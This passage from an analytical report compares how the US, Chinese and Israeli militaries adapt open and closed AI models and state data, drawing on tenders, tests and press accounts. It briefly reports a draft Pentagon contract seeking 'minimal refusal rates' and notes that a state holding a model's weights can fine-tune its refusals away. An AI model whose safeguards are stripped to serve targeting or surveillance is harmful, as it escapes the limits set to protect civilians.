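| Simulated ship, all angles | 45 | 26% | 87% |
| Simulated ship, from the side and above | 49 | 31% | 86% |
| Simulated ship, almost straight down | 34 | 18% | 92% |

The detector was usually right when it marked a radar or launcher, but it missed about three in four of them in the simulated scene. Gupta and colleagues doubt that any military would field it. The simulation may exaggerate the failure, because a detector trained on photographs can fail on computer graphics as well as on unfamiliar viewing angles.

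The Zhousidun dataset is evidence, in one respect, against the idea that exclusive data gives a military edge rivals cannot copy. Its images came from news media, military websites and Google Earth, so whoever made it needed no secret source, and a foreign laboratory could reproduce the resulting model once it had the dataset. Pictures of warships, tanks and aircraft are hard to monopolise because they operate where others can photograph them.

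The drop from 92.6 to 45 partly supports the premise, since public pictures lacked the views that a real attack would need. A navy that had flown drones around the ships would have those views. But Gupta and colleagues expect that adding a few real images to a set like Zhousidun would make the weak detector powerful. That agrees with the Dutch result, in which a handful of real photographs of each vehicle accounted for most of the improvement.

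### Synthetic substitutes

A state without real footage can generate synthetic images. The Dutch researchers rendered three-dimensional models of the vehicles in varied settings. They also fine-tuned an image generator on the same few real photographs and used it to create new scenes. In the best version, outlines taken from the three-dimensional models guided how the generator placed each vehicle.

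| Training images | With 8 real photographs per vehicle | With 24 real photographs per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and simulated | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, simulated and AI-generated | 82.7 | 89.3 |

Synthetic images raised the score by almost 20 points when real photographs were scarce and by about six when there were more. Eight real photographs plus synthetic images did as well as 24 real photographs alone. A rival with a small collection can therefore make up much of its disadvantage cheaply, while a state that already has many real images gains less from the same technique.

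Synthetic images don't remove the need for real ones. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, review why models trained on synthetic images do worse in the real world. Simulations differ from reality in lighting, texture, sensor noise and clutter, and a model may learn to rely on quirks of the software. Making the images more varied often helps more than making them more realistic. Adding a few real photographs probably helps because it corrects for the quirks. Some real conditions, such as an enemy's new camouflage, are impossible to anticipate, so the researchers suspect that no simulation can fully close the gap.

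Research on image generators is another reason for caution. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes a comparison in which classifiers trained on images from the generator Stable Diffusion consistently did worse than classifiers trained on real images selected from the generator's own training data. Synthetic images helped Thermal-Det, a detector for thermal cameras, score 0.511 on one benchmark, against 0.482 for the next-best detector in the comparison. On another benchmark, Thermal-Det scored about 0.1, no better than a rival built for colour images.

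### Data that a state can't use

A state can also lose the benefit of exclusive data by guarding it too closely. The American armed forces are the best-documented case, though much of the evidence is several years old. Ryseff wrote in 2020 that data from an Army tank could not easily be combined with data from a Marine Corps tank, let alone a British one. C4ISRNET's *Want better AI for the DoD?* (2021) criticised a former practice in which Pentagon offices treated data as a currency and held on to it, so that a request could take months even with senior support. Labelling contractors sometimes tried to claim ownership of the data they had labelled.

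According to an article in War on the Rocks, analysts spend up to 80% of their time finding, getting access to and cleaning data. At 80%, halving that work would triple the time left for analysis, from 20% to 60%, without any new data.

Some of the secrecy is justified. C4ISRNET acknowledged that an adversary who obtained training data could use them to reverse-engineer a military algorithm. In the Zhousidun case, the Berkeley researchers rebuilt a plausible model from a single leaked file. The same concern restricts suppliers. Makers of language models often want customers' data to improve their products, but American rules stop them from licensing out models trained on proprietary or classified data, according to the Mack Institute, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. A supplier that can't reuse its work will charge more or put in less effort.

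Ukraine's platform avoids part of this problem by bringing developers' code to the data, so they can train on footage that the ministry would never let them take away. The ministry decides what each company may use. The delay in releasing footage keeps Ukrainian positions safe, but if it lasts more than six weeks, companies may be training models to recognise Russian drones that newer designs have already replaced.

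## What armed forces have built on open models and on state data

Ukraine publishes a detection rate for its combat AI. Most armed forces publish nothing similar, so outsiders rely on research papers, purchase notices, company announcements and leaks. A research paper shows that someone built and tested a prototype, usually with their own test. A purchase notice shows what a unit wanted to buy, whether or not it ever received it. Fielded systems are ones soldiers use in their work, but even wide use doesn't show that they fight better with them. That would take a comparison of results with and without the system, and none of the cases below includes one from combat.

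### ChatBIT

The best-known military adaptation of an open model is ChatBIT, which Chinese researchers built from an American model, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported on a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The team fine-tuned Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue and meant ChatBIT to process intelligence and answer questions from people making operational decisions. They hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, simulation training and command.

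The team reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when the project began. They didn't define performance, so the figure is hard to interpret, and they didn't say whether ChatBIT had entered service.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that it amounted to much, calling 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most large models. The comparison is a little unfair, since the records only had to add military vocabulary and habits of answering to what Llama already contained. But Pineau was right to question what the records added, and the reported score is too vague to show it.

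Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that the PLA had no authorisation, but this made no practical difference because the weights were already public. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* also quotes a Meta spokesperson calling the role of one outdated model "irrelevant" when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Meta had an interest in playing the matter down, but Chinese researchers did soon have better models of their own to build on.

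Two researchers at the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China also wrote that they had used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming from aircraft, and a third paper described police using Llama to process large amounts of data. All three cases, including ChatBIT, come from research papers.

### DeepSeek and Qwen in Chinese tenders

After DeepSeek's R1 gave the PLA a strong domestic model in January 2025, evidence of military interest began to appear in purchase notices as well as papers. Reuters reporters saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year involving DeepSeek's models and one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools.

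The PLA's purchasing site posts about 25,000 notices a day. If the "dozens" of notices for DeepSeek numbered 50, they made up roughly one in 90,000. That share doesn't include secret purchases.

The notices are more useful for learning what units want the models for. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes several from 2025. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises others that two committees of the US House of Representatives collected.

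| Date of notice | What the unit wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for an office network that staff could adapt locally | Zhipu's GLM |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek |
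| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May 2026 | Tools for writing software and building AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |

Much of this is office work. Several notices require the model to run on the military's own network, which rules out a closed model from an American company. The May 2026 project named four model families, which kept the unit's choice of supplier open, much as Dahlgren recommends the Pentagon do.

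The sixteen H100s in the chip order are also half the number that Hyperstack needed to run Kimi K3. The laboratory asked to use a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, which are far smaller than the best open models. A military laboratory of this kind is therefore well behind the open frontier and further behind the closed one.

Counting notices can overstate what exists. A notice from July 2026 also specified DeepSeek for a cyber range and repeated the phrase "intelligent attack" from March 2025, so the two notices may describe the same project or share a template. McFaul and Bresnick themselves warn that public documents don't support comprehensive claims about how far the PLA has adopted AI. The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

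The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

Cheung and Lau found that private companies, not state-owned ones, won most of the state contracts for tools built on DeepSeek's freely available models. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private firm that builds its machines mainly around Huawei's processors and is cleared to work on secret projects. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories, not the government, train China's most capable models.

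### What Chinese developers report

Developers' own figures are more impressive than the tenders but weaker as evidence. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that it said could use DeepSeek to carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. The unveiling shows that the vehicle exists, but it is little evidence of how well it works outside a display. Reuters could not confirm that companies had built all the products in the documents it reviewed.

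Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and both figures look odd. At more than 200 scenarios a second, either each assessment was very short or an ordinary simulation program did most of the scoring. The human planners would have to finish a scenario every 17 seconds. The result also measures only speed, not the quality of the plans.

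Cheung and Lau describe a paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology which says that DeepSeek used about 40% less energy in training than models of GPT-4's class. Another study estimates DeepSeek's size at about an eighth of GPT-4's and concludes that it could run on drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so that comparison is a guess. The energy saving matters to whoever trains the model but makes little difference to running it on a drone.

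Other Chinese specialists are more sceptical. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy think R1 is too large for small autonomous vehicles. They prefer V3, which they describe as more compact, but note that it reasons less deeply and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. The full versions of R1 and V3 are the same size, so the experts either meant cut-down versions or misunderstood the models. Institutes that evaluated DeepSeek for defence work also found unsteady response times and results they couldn't reliably reproduce when the network was under strain.

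Organisational resistance appears in Chinese sources too. Colville's *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army* summarises an article in which researchers in the commission's Joint Staff describe a "trust crisis" over systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect, and inertia in a traditional military. Colville cautions that the PLA may have allowed publication as a signal or a deception. Still, Horowitz's theory of adoption would predict such resistance.

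The larger weakness may be data. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by CSET researchers reposted by QOSHE, points out that military AI needs material that isn't on the internet, such as classified images of equipment and the electromagnetic signatures of radars. The PLA has little combat experience and lacks many of these datasets. The researchers read thousands of its procurement requests and found, above all, that the PLA builds prototypes quickly and cheaply. They expect this to speed up its learning even when some systems fail. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses similar requests from 2023 and 2024 to map the PLA's priorities in command, surveillance and targeting.

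A Reuters review of distillation by Chinese military researchers, also carried by MyJoyOnline, describes work at PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. The unit's researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and then trained a domestic model on the summaries. The domestic model ran entirely inside military networks. The National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model for drones, and the Academy of Military Sciences tested a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations at sea.

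### American versions of open models

The United States began adapting Llama for its own forces around the time the ChatBIT story broke. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) records that Meta changed its policy in November 2024 to let US government agencies and defence contractors use its models for cybersecurity and intelligence. That month Scale AI, an American company that prepares training data, announced Defense Llama. The company had fine-tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine, the law of armed conflict and Pentagon policy, and offered the model inside controlled government networks for planning operations and studying adversaries' weaknesses.

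Scale's advertising included a sample answer about which bombs to use against a building. Weapons experts who spoke to The Intercept, an American news site, called the advice worthless. One sample isn't enough to judge a model, but companies normally choose samples that make their products look good.

Better evidence exists for *EdgeRunner 20B*, the military version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The company EdgeRunner AI produced the model's 1.6 million training records almost automatically. One language model summarised each military document, a second wrote questions and answers from it, and a third accepted, repaired or rejected each pair. The company compared the model with GPT-5, testing both with brief, moderate and long reasoning.

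| Test | Questions | Who prepared it | Result against GPT-5 (short, medium, long reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry and combat arms | 180 | AI-assisted, checked by three Army officers | Tie, tie, win |
| Battlefield medicine | 446 | AI-assisted, checked by three Army officers | Tie, tie, loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Written by a former Army cyber expert without AI | Tie, tie, tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | AI-assisted, checked by three Army officers | Loss, win, win |

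Seven of the twelve comparisons were ties, meaning only that the difference was too small to rule out chance. For example, EdgeRunner 20B made about 32% more errors than GPT-5 in the medical test at medium reasoning, and this counted as a tie. With long reasoning, it made about a third fewer errors than GPT-5 on infantry questions but about 70% more on medical ones. A medic with a network connection would do better with GPT-5.

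That condition is the developers' main argument for a model small enough to run on a laptop, and American commanders have shown interest in the idea. In May 2025, officials from OpenAI, Scale AI and US European Command discussed tools that could run on local computers and draw on narrower datasets, according to Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025).

EdgeRunner AI keeps its test questions secret for security reasons, but US service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. A language model graded the answers rather than an officer. The experiment was careful, but the company has a commercial interest in the result, and the experiment does not show a unit using the model in the field.

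Other open models are now on the Pentagon's approved list. In May 2026 the department cleared eight companies for its classified networks, and Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, reported that it wanted to avoid depending on any one of them. Two of the eight, Nvidia and Reflection AI, were included largely for open models. Nvidia offered its Nemotron family, but Reflection AI, a start-up that Nvidia backs, had not yet released a model, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

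Most American soldiers who use a chatbot at work use a closed one. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform, opened in December 2025 with a military version of Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of August 2026 it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, and that the Pentagon was adding versions of ChatGPT and Grok. No open model in the American record has nearly as many users. The 1.7 million figure counts people who have used the service and doesn't measure what they got from it.

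The platform is also meant for office work. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported OpenAI's view that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power to be a good fit for combat. A former official who had helped test a frontier model for the platform called the preparation "arduous".

### Maven in the war on Iran

The Maven Smart System is the main example of a closed system using state data in a large war. Palantir's software combines the Pentagon's intelligence, including satellite and drone imagery, to help officers find and choose targets. Until the dispute over its terms, Anthropic's Claude was among the few language models available on classified networks, mostly through Maven. TechSpot reports that the military used Claude during the Iran conflict and in the operation against Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro earlier in 2026.

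The war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in November, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't mean that anyone approved a target in 86 seconds, since many teams can work at once and planners can prepare target lists long before a war, though those lists go out of date unless someone keeps checking them.

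One of the strikes hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute this to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told interviewers in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

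These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If the file on the building was old and the software displayed it accurately, Palantir could be right about its product and the officials right about the intelligence. A human could have approved the target and still relied too heavily on what the screen showed. The companies also have contracts to protect, and officials may prefer to blame a machine or a database rather than a commander. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

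If outdated intelligence was the main cause, the case is a problem for the argument that exclusive data gives an edge. The United States had information about Iranian buildings that few rivals could match, and some of it was wrong on the day. A better model would not necessarily have caught the error, because a stale record contains no sign that the building has changed. Someone has to collect a new image and compare it with the old one.

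The number of strikes is good evidence that Maven works at scale and under pressure, but not that it made the campaign more effective. That would depend on how valuable the targets were and how many of them American forces could have struck without it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon soon fought over who sets the limits on Claude, a closed model used in Maven. According to OpIndia's *Pentagon signs deals with 8 major tech companies to deploy AI*, Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, Anthropic sued. A judge initially issued an injunction, but the company stayed off the list of approved suppliers.

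OpenAI signed shortly afterwards, and public protest led the company to amend the contract to bar domestic surveillance. OpenAI's published terms tie the limits on handling private information to existing law, such as the Fourth Amendment, and to the Pentagon's own directives. The company can also place its own security-cleared engineers alongside the users. In practice, its position differs from Anthropic's in who decides a hard case. Limits tied to the law change when the law does, while Anthropic wanted two limits that would hold whatever the law allowed.

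Another document suggests that the Pentagon also wanted a model that refuses less often. The Intercept (2026) obtained contract language that refers to "minimal refusal rates" and under which OpenAI would test and refine "Mission Models" for national security work. A government lawyer then said the document was not the final version, and a Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. These statements do not rule out that the department asked for it earlier.

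A ministry that holds a model's weights avoids this argument, because it can fine-tune away the refusals itself.

The dispute also gives a rough idea of how long it takes to replace a closed model. The designation was already public by 2 March, when the Foreign Affairs essay on China's military AI criticised it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, as of 11 September, officials expected to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October. On that schedule, the switch would take the world's richest military about seven months, even with other closed frontier models available throughout. That is at the top of the range for how far open models trail closed ones. A force that loses its closed supplier therefore loses roughly as much time switching as it would have lost by starting with an open model.

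The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of open models, since switching between them also requires testing and security approval. But the owner of an open model can choose when to switch.

### The Israeli intelligence model

Israel's signals-intelligence agency, Unit 8200, combined civilian know-how with data that only a state could collect. The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported in March 2025 that the unit was training a large language model on intercepted Arabic phone calls and text messages, many of them from Palestinians in the occupied territories. Analysts would be able to ask the model questions about the people under surveillance.

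The unit built it because commercial models had learned mostly from standard written Arabic, while people speak dialect on the telephone. The public internet has no comparable collection of private conversations. The year before, a former intelligence technologist had told a conference in Tel Aviv that the team tried to gather all the Arabic data the state had ever held. The unit also drew on reservists from technology firms. The Israeli company AI21 Labs confirmed that some of its staff had worked on the project during their reserve duty.

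This model fits the argument for exclusive data more closely than any other known language model. Police video in China helps firms to recognise faces. Those firms could have bought or collected other pictures of faces, but nobody could buy these conversations. The benefit is also specific, because the model is supposed to understand the speech of one population.

The model's performance is unknown. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, the reporters could not establish whether the unit had deployed it, and the Israeli military declined to discuss it. Given its training data, it plausibly understands dialect better than a commercial model does. Answering questions reliably about a particular person is harder, because language models can confidently state things their sources don't support, and an analyst who doesn't check the recording won't notice.

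The data would also give Israel little edge against a state of similar strength. Palestinian groups don't need a model that understands their own speech, and Iran's commanders speak Persian. Exclusive access to one population's conversations helps a state watch that population and fight armed groups within it far more than it helps against another army.

### Which route suits which task

| Case | Route | Data | Public evidence |
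|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT (China) | Open: Llama 2 | 100,000 military dialogue records | Research paper; no sign of service use |
| DeepSeek and Qwen tools (China) | Open, fitted by mostly private contractors | The buyer's own documents and sensor data, where stated | Tenders, patents, demonstrations; no confirmed use in operations |
| Defense Llama (US) | Open: Llama 3 | Doctrine, law of war, Pentagon policy | Company announcement; criticism of one sample answer |
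| EdgeRunner 20B (US) | Open: gpt-oss-20b | 1.6 million records from military documents and websites | Developers' own tests against GPT-5 |
| GenAI.mil (US) | Closed | Unclassified work material | In wide use; 1.7 million users |
| Maven with Claude (US) | Closed | Classified intelligence and imagery | Used in war; effect unmeasured, Minab findings unpublished |
| Unit 8200's model (Israel) | State project with civilian expertise | Intercepted Arabic conversations | Press reports from insiders; deployment unconfirmed |

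Closed systems have the stronger record of use, and Maven is the only system in the table with reported use in a major war. Part of that lead exists because the Pentagon already had Maven and could pay for the best closed models, while China's armed forces cannot openly buy Claude or ChatGPT and would have used open models in any case. Secrecy also hides more of China's use, since researchers mostly see what units ask for and rarely what they receive.

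The evidence favours open models for paperwork, translation, document search and training on isolated networks. EdgeRunner 20B, a small open model, can compete with a stronger closed model on questions drawn from military manuals, and Chinese units have repeatedly asked for the same kind of tool. Patrick McSpadden, a retired US Air Force intelligence officer, would similarly use open models to help maintain aircraft, forecast shortages and draft the daily orders for air operations, but keep closed models for the most sensitive intelligence, advanced weapons and strategic planning.

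Closed systems fed with state data work better for large-scale targeting, at least for a country that can afford them. The hard part is connecting many sources of intelligence and keeping them current, and Palantir's software has a long head start in this. The choice of language model matters less, which is why the Pentagon could plan to replace Claude within a year.

Spoken dialect and radar signatures join drone footage among the areas where exclusive data matter most, whichever kind of model the state starts from.

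Hacking is the least settled case. The PLA has asked for DeepSeek in its cyber training, but no public record connects the model to a Chinese military attack. The closest evidence that an open model has helped an attacker comes from crime or espionage against banks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that someone broke into several large South Korean financial institutions within days in late September and early October, using a Chinese open-source testing tool that used a DeepSeek model.

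## The capacities of the United States and China for each route

Most of the closed systems that soldiers already use are American, while Chinese firms publish most of the strongest open models. China's government can also direct state companies to pool their data. Each country's progress on either route also depends on its chips, money and people. The United States leads by much more in chips and money than in models, where it is only a few months ahead.

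### Chips and computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that most of the world's compute probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories, so the American share overstates the country's effort to build better models.

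The gap in new supply is wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's average chip is also nearly seven times as powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated performance, Huawei's expected output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, about 26 times as much.

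Memory is the tightest constraint on Huawei's AI chip output. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, and Chinese factories make little of it. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign parts this year. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

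Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them together, 384 in one system against 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. China is also building power supplies for data centres quickly, which helps because weaker chips need more electricity for the same work. But Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

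American supply is also vulnerable, since a single Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in the country's data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A war over Taiwan would hurt both countries, though Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in semiconductor supply.

### Money and people

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) compiles spending figures from Stanford and Goldman Sachs. Together with Epoch's chip estimates, these figures show how uneven the contest is.

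| Input | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Output of the main chip designer, 2026 | 23 million H100-equivalents (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Capital spending by the largest technology firms, 2026 | About $764 billion | About $102 billion |

Nvidia sells worldwide, so not all of its output adds to American supply. The private investment figure also understates Chinese funding because it omits much of what government funds put in. Chinese firms still have less income to reinvest. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

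Most measurements find a lag of only a few months, which is shorter than such a gap in compute would suggest. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose analysis Heffernan summarises, calculated that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute should give a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation removes roughly half of that lead, leaving about six and a half months. These figures come from a model, but if they are roughly right, China's capacity for the open route depends as much on access to American models' answers as on chips.

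The two countries are much closer in talent. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, cites a count by The Economist, based on papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that puts both well ahead of all other countries in top researchers. The newsletter gives less weight to China's large number of AI patents, since Chinese applicants file fewer than a tenth of their applications abroad.

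Where these people work matters for both routes. American expertise is concentrated in private laboratories, and the government is trying to draw on it. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers and to set up a reserve of outside experts they can call on.

### Who builds China's open models

Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. Most are private companies, including start-ups such as Moonshot and Z.ai and established firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. Central state enterprises play little part. In December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' comparisons of answers. Developers can game such rankings, but a year later the best open model on other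 measures is still Chinese.

Commercial motives explain much of why Chinese firms release open models. Releasing models earns researchers credit abroad, and competitors' free models put pressure on firms that keep theirs closed. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of proprietary models, began publishing its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that government support played a substantial role but was not the only cause, and they see no guarantee that the support will continue.

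At a meeting in February 2026, Zhang Yuzhuo, who chairs the commission that supervises China's central state-owned enterprises, told them to become key providers of computing infrastructure, invest more in it and manage their data better, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026). He also called for breakthroughs in their own language models. The enterprises were encouraged at the same meeting to expand their open-source communities, so Beijing evidently considers state-backed and open-source development compatible.

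The division of labour suits China's shortage of chips. Private developers use scarce compute to build a few general models, and state companies adapt them to power grids or steelworks, which takes far less compute. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told a US congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology and not to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in all areas (Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). A model a few months old is good enough for that aim.

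### Data and the power to gather it

Beijing has more legal power over data than Washington, since it can requisition companies' records and order state-owned enterprises to cooperate. So far it has achieved less than these powers would suggest, because state companies still withhold data from one another and the new National Data Group has only just begun work.

The US government owns a great deal of data but has to work through contracts and existing law to bring in data from others. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), President Trump's November 2025 order published in the Federal Register, describes federal scientific datasets as the largest such collection in the world. It lets the Energy Department add data from universities and approved companies, subject to rules on classification, privacy and intellectual property. Companies that contribute trade secrets can expect the department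 to protect them. These protections slow the pooling of data but give companies a reason to take part.

The United States leads China in military data, however, because American forces have recent combat experience and the intelligence archives behind Maven, while the PLA has little comparable.

### How seamless is military-civil fusion?

*Red Lines (2026)*, a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, describes a Communist Party that "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". China's policy of military-civil fusion does aim to do this. If it had succeeded, the PLA would probably have privileged access to the best civilian laboratories and their data.

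The contracts suggest a more ordinary relationship. Cheung and Lau found that private companies won most of the DeepSeek work, and these companies got it through tenders, much as the Pentagon's suppliers do. The winners, like Shanxi 100 Trust, often install someone else's model. Since the weights are public, a contractor doesn't need DeepSeek's help or consent, so a tender that names DeepSeek isn't evidence that DeepSeek works for the PLA. Where the notices identify the data a tool would use, the data is the buyer's own and not records handed over by a technology firm.

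Beijing also uses subsidies and tax incentives to encourage technology firms to repurpose their products for defence, according to an essay by CSET researchers reposted on QOSHE. Beijing would have less need of these incentives if it could simply order the work.

Some Chinese AI firms have close ties to the state. State bodies hold 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company, officers from a PLA cyber bureau reportedly visited Zhipu, and the Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. These ties give the state ways to pressure the firms, and secret contracts may go further than public ones. The evidence so far suggests that the state has unusual influence over its AI firms, but not that they form a single organisation that can move models and data wherever it wants.

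The PLA's obstacles are more about people than technology. Besides the "trust crisis" and inertia that its Joint Staff researchers described, the CSET essay reports that China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and hope decision-support software will make up for their officers' limited battlefield experience. Those same officers would have to notice when the software is wrong. The researchers fear that relying on it too heavily could lead the PLA to misread an opponent's signals.

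The PLA's quick, cheap prototyping gives it an advantage over the United States, whose acquisition process the essay calls glacial. The 2026 defence authorisation act includes measures to speed up acquisition. The two forces want similar capabilities, such as swarms of cheap drones and networks that link sensors to commanders, so the researchers expect any technological advantage to be short-lived. They expect the outcome to depend on which side can put improvements into wide use faster.

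### Washington's moves towards each route

The US government's lead in AI rests largely on what it buys from private companies. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, writes with Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that the national security enterprise "runs on AI infrastructure it does not own". Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the strongest models belong to closed laboratories. Since mid-2025 the Trump administration has tried to reduce that dependence through some support for open models and state data.

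The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for open American models. The RAND paper *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) describes this as a shift from the earlier reliance on proprietary models. China published its own plan that summer, also favouring open models, and an expert writing in War on the Rocks thought China had a head start.

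American developers have since caught up in small models but not in large ones. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, the same as Alibaba's older Qwen 3.8-27B, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Small models matter to armed forces because they can run on equipment in the field. But Google hasn't released a new generation of its open Gemma models since April, and no law or budget requires any American laboratory to publish its best work.

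**The Genesis Mission.** The same plan called scientific data a "national strategic asset" (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*), and the Genesis Mission is the attempt to use that data. The Energy Department is building a platform that combines its supercomputers with federal datasets, so that researchers can train specialised scientific models and have AI agents plan and run experiments. The targets include nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors.

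FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported that about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission after a year, and that industry had promised $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help. China's National Data Group, by comparison, has capital of 30 billion yuan, or about $4 billion. The industry pledge equals about 0.3% of what the largest American technology firms expect to spend on infrastructure this year. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis work at about $468 million. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, acknowledges that funding limits it.

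*Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the firms behind the industry contribution. The American state-backed route therefore relies on the same companies that dominate closed frontier AI. Its data would help design a reactor or a new alloy, but they contain little information about what an enemy's vehicles look like.

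The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) comes closest to combining the routes. It directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and gives them 120 days to speed up the purchase of the most advanced ones. It also orders the military, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department to set up shared exchanges for data and models that work across separate secure networks. The exchanges are meant to address the old problem of offices hoarding what they collect. The Energy Department must also use Genesis to develop AI for national security missions.

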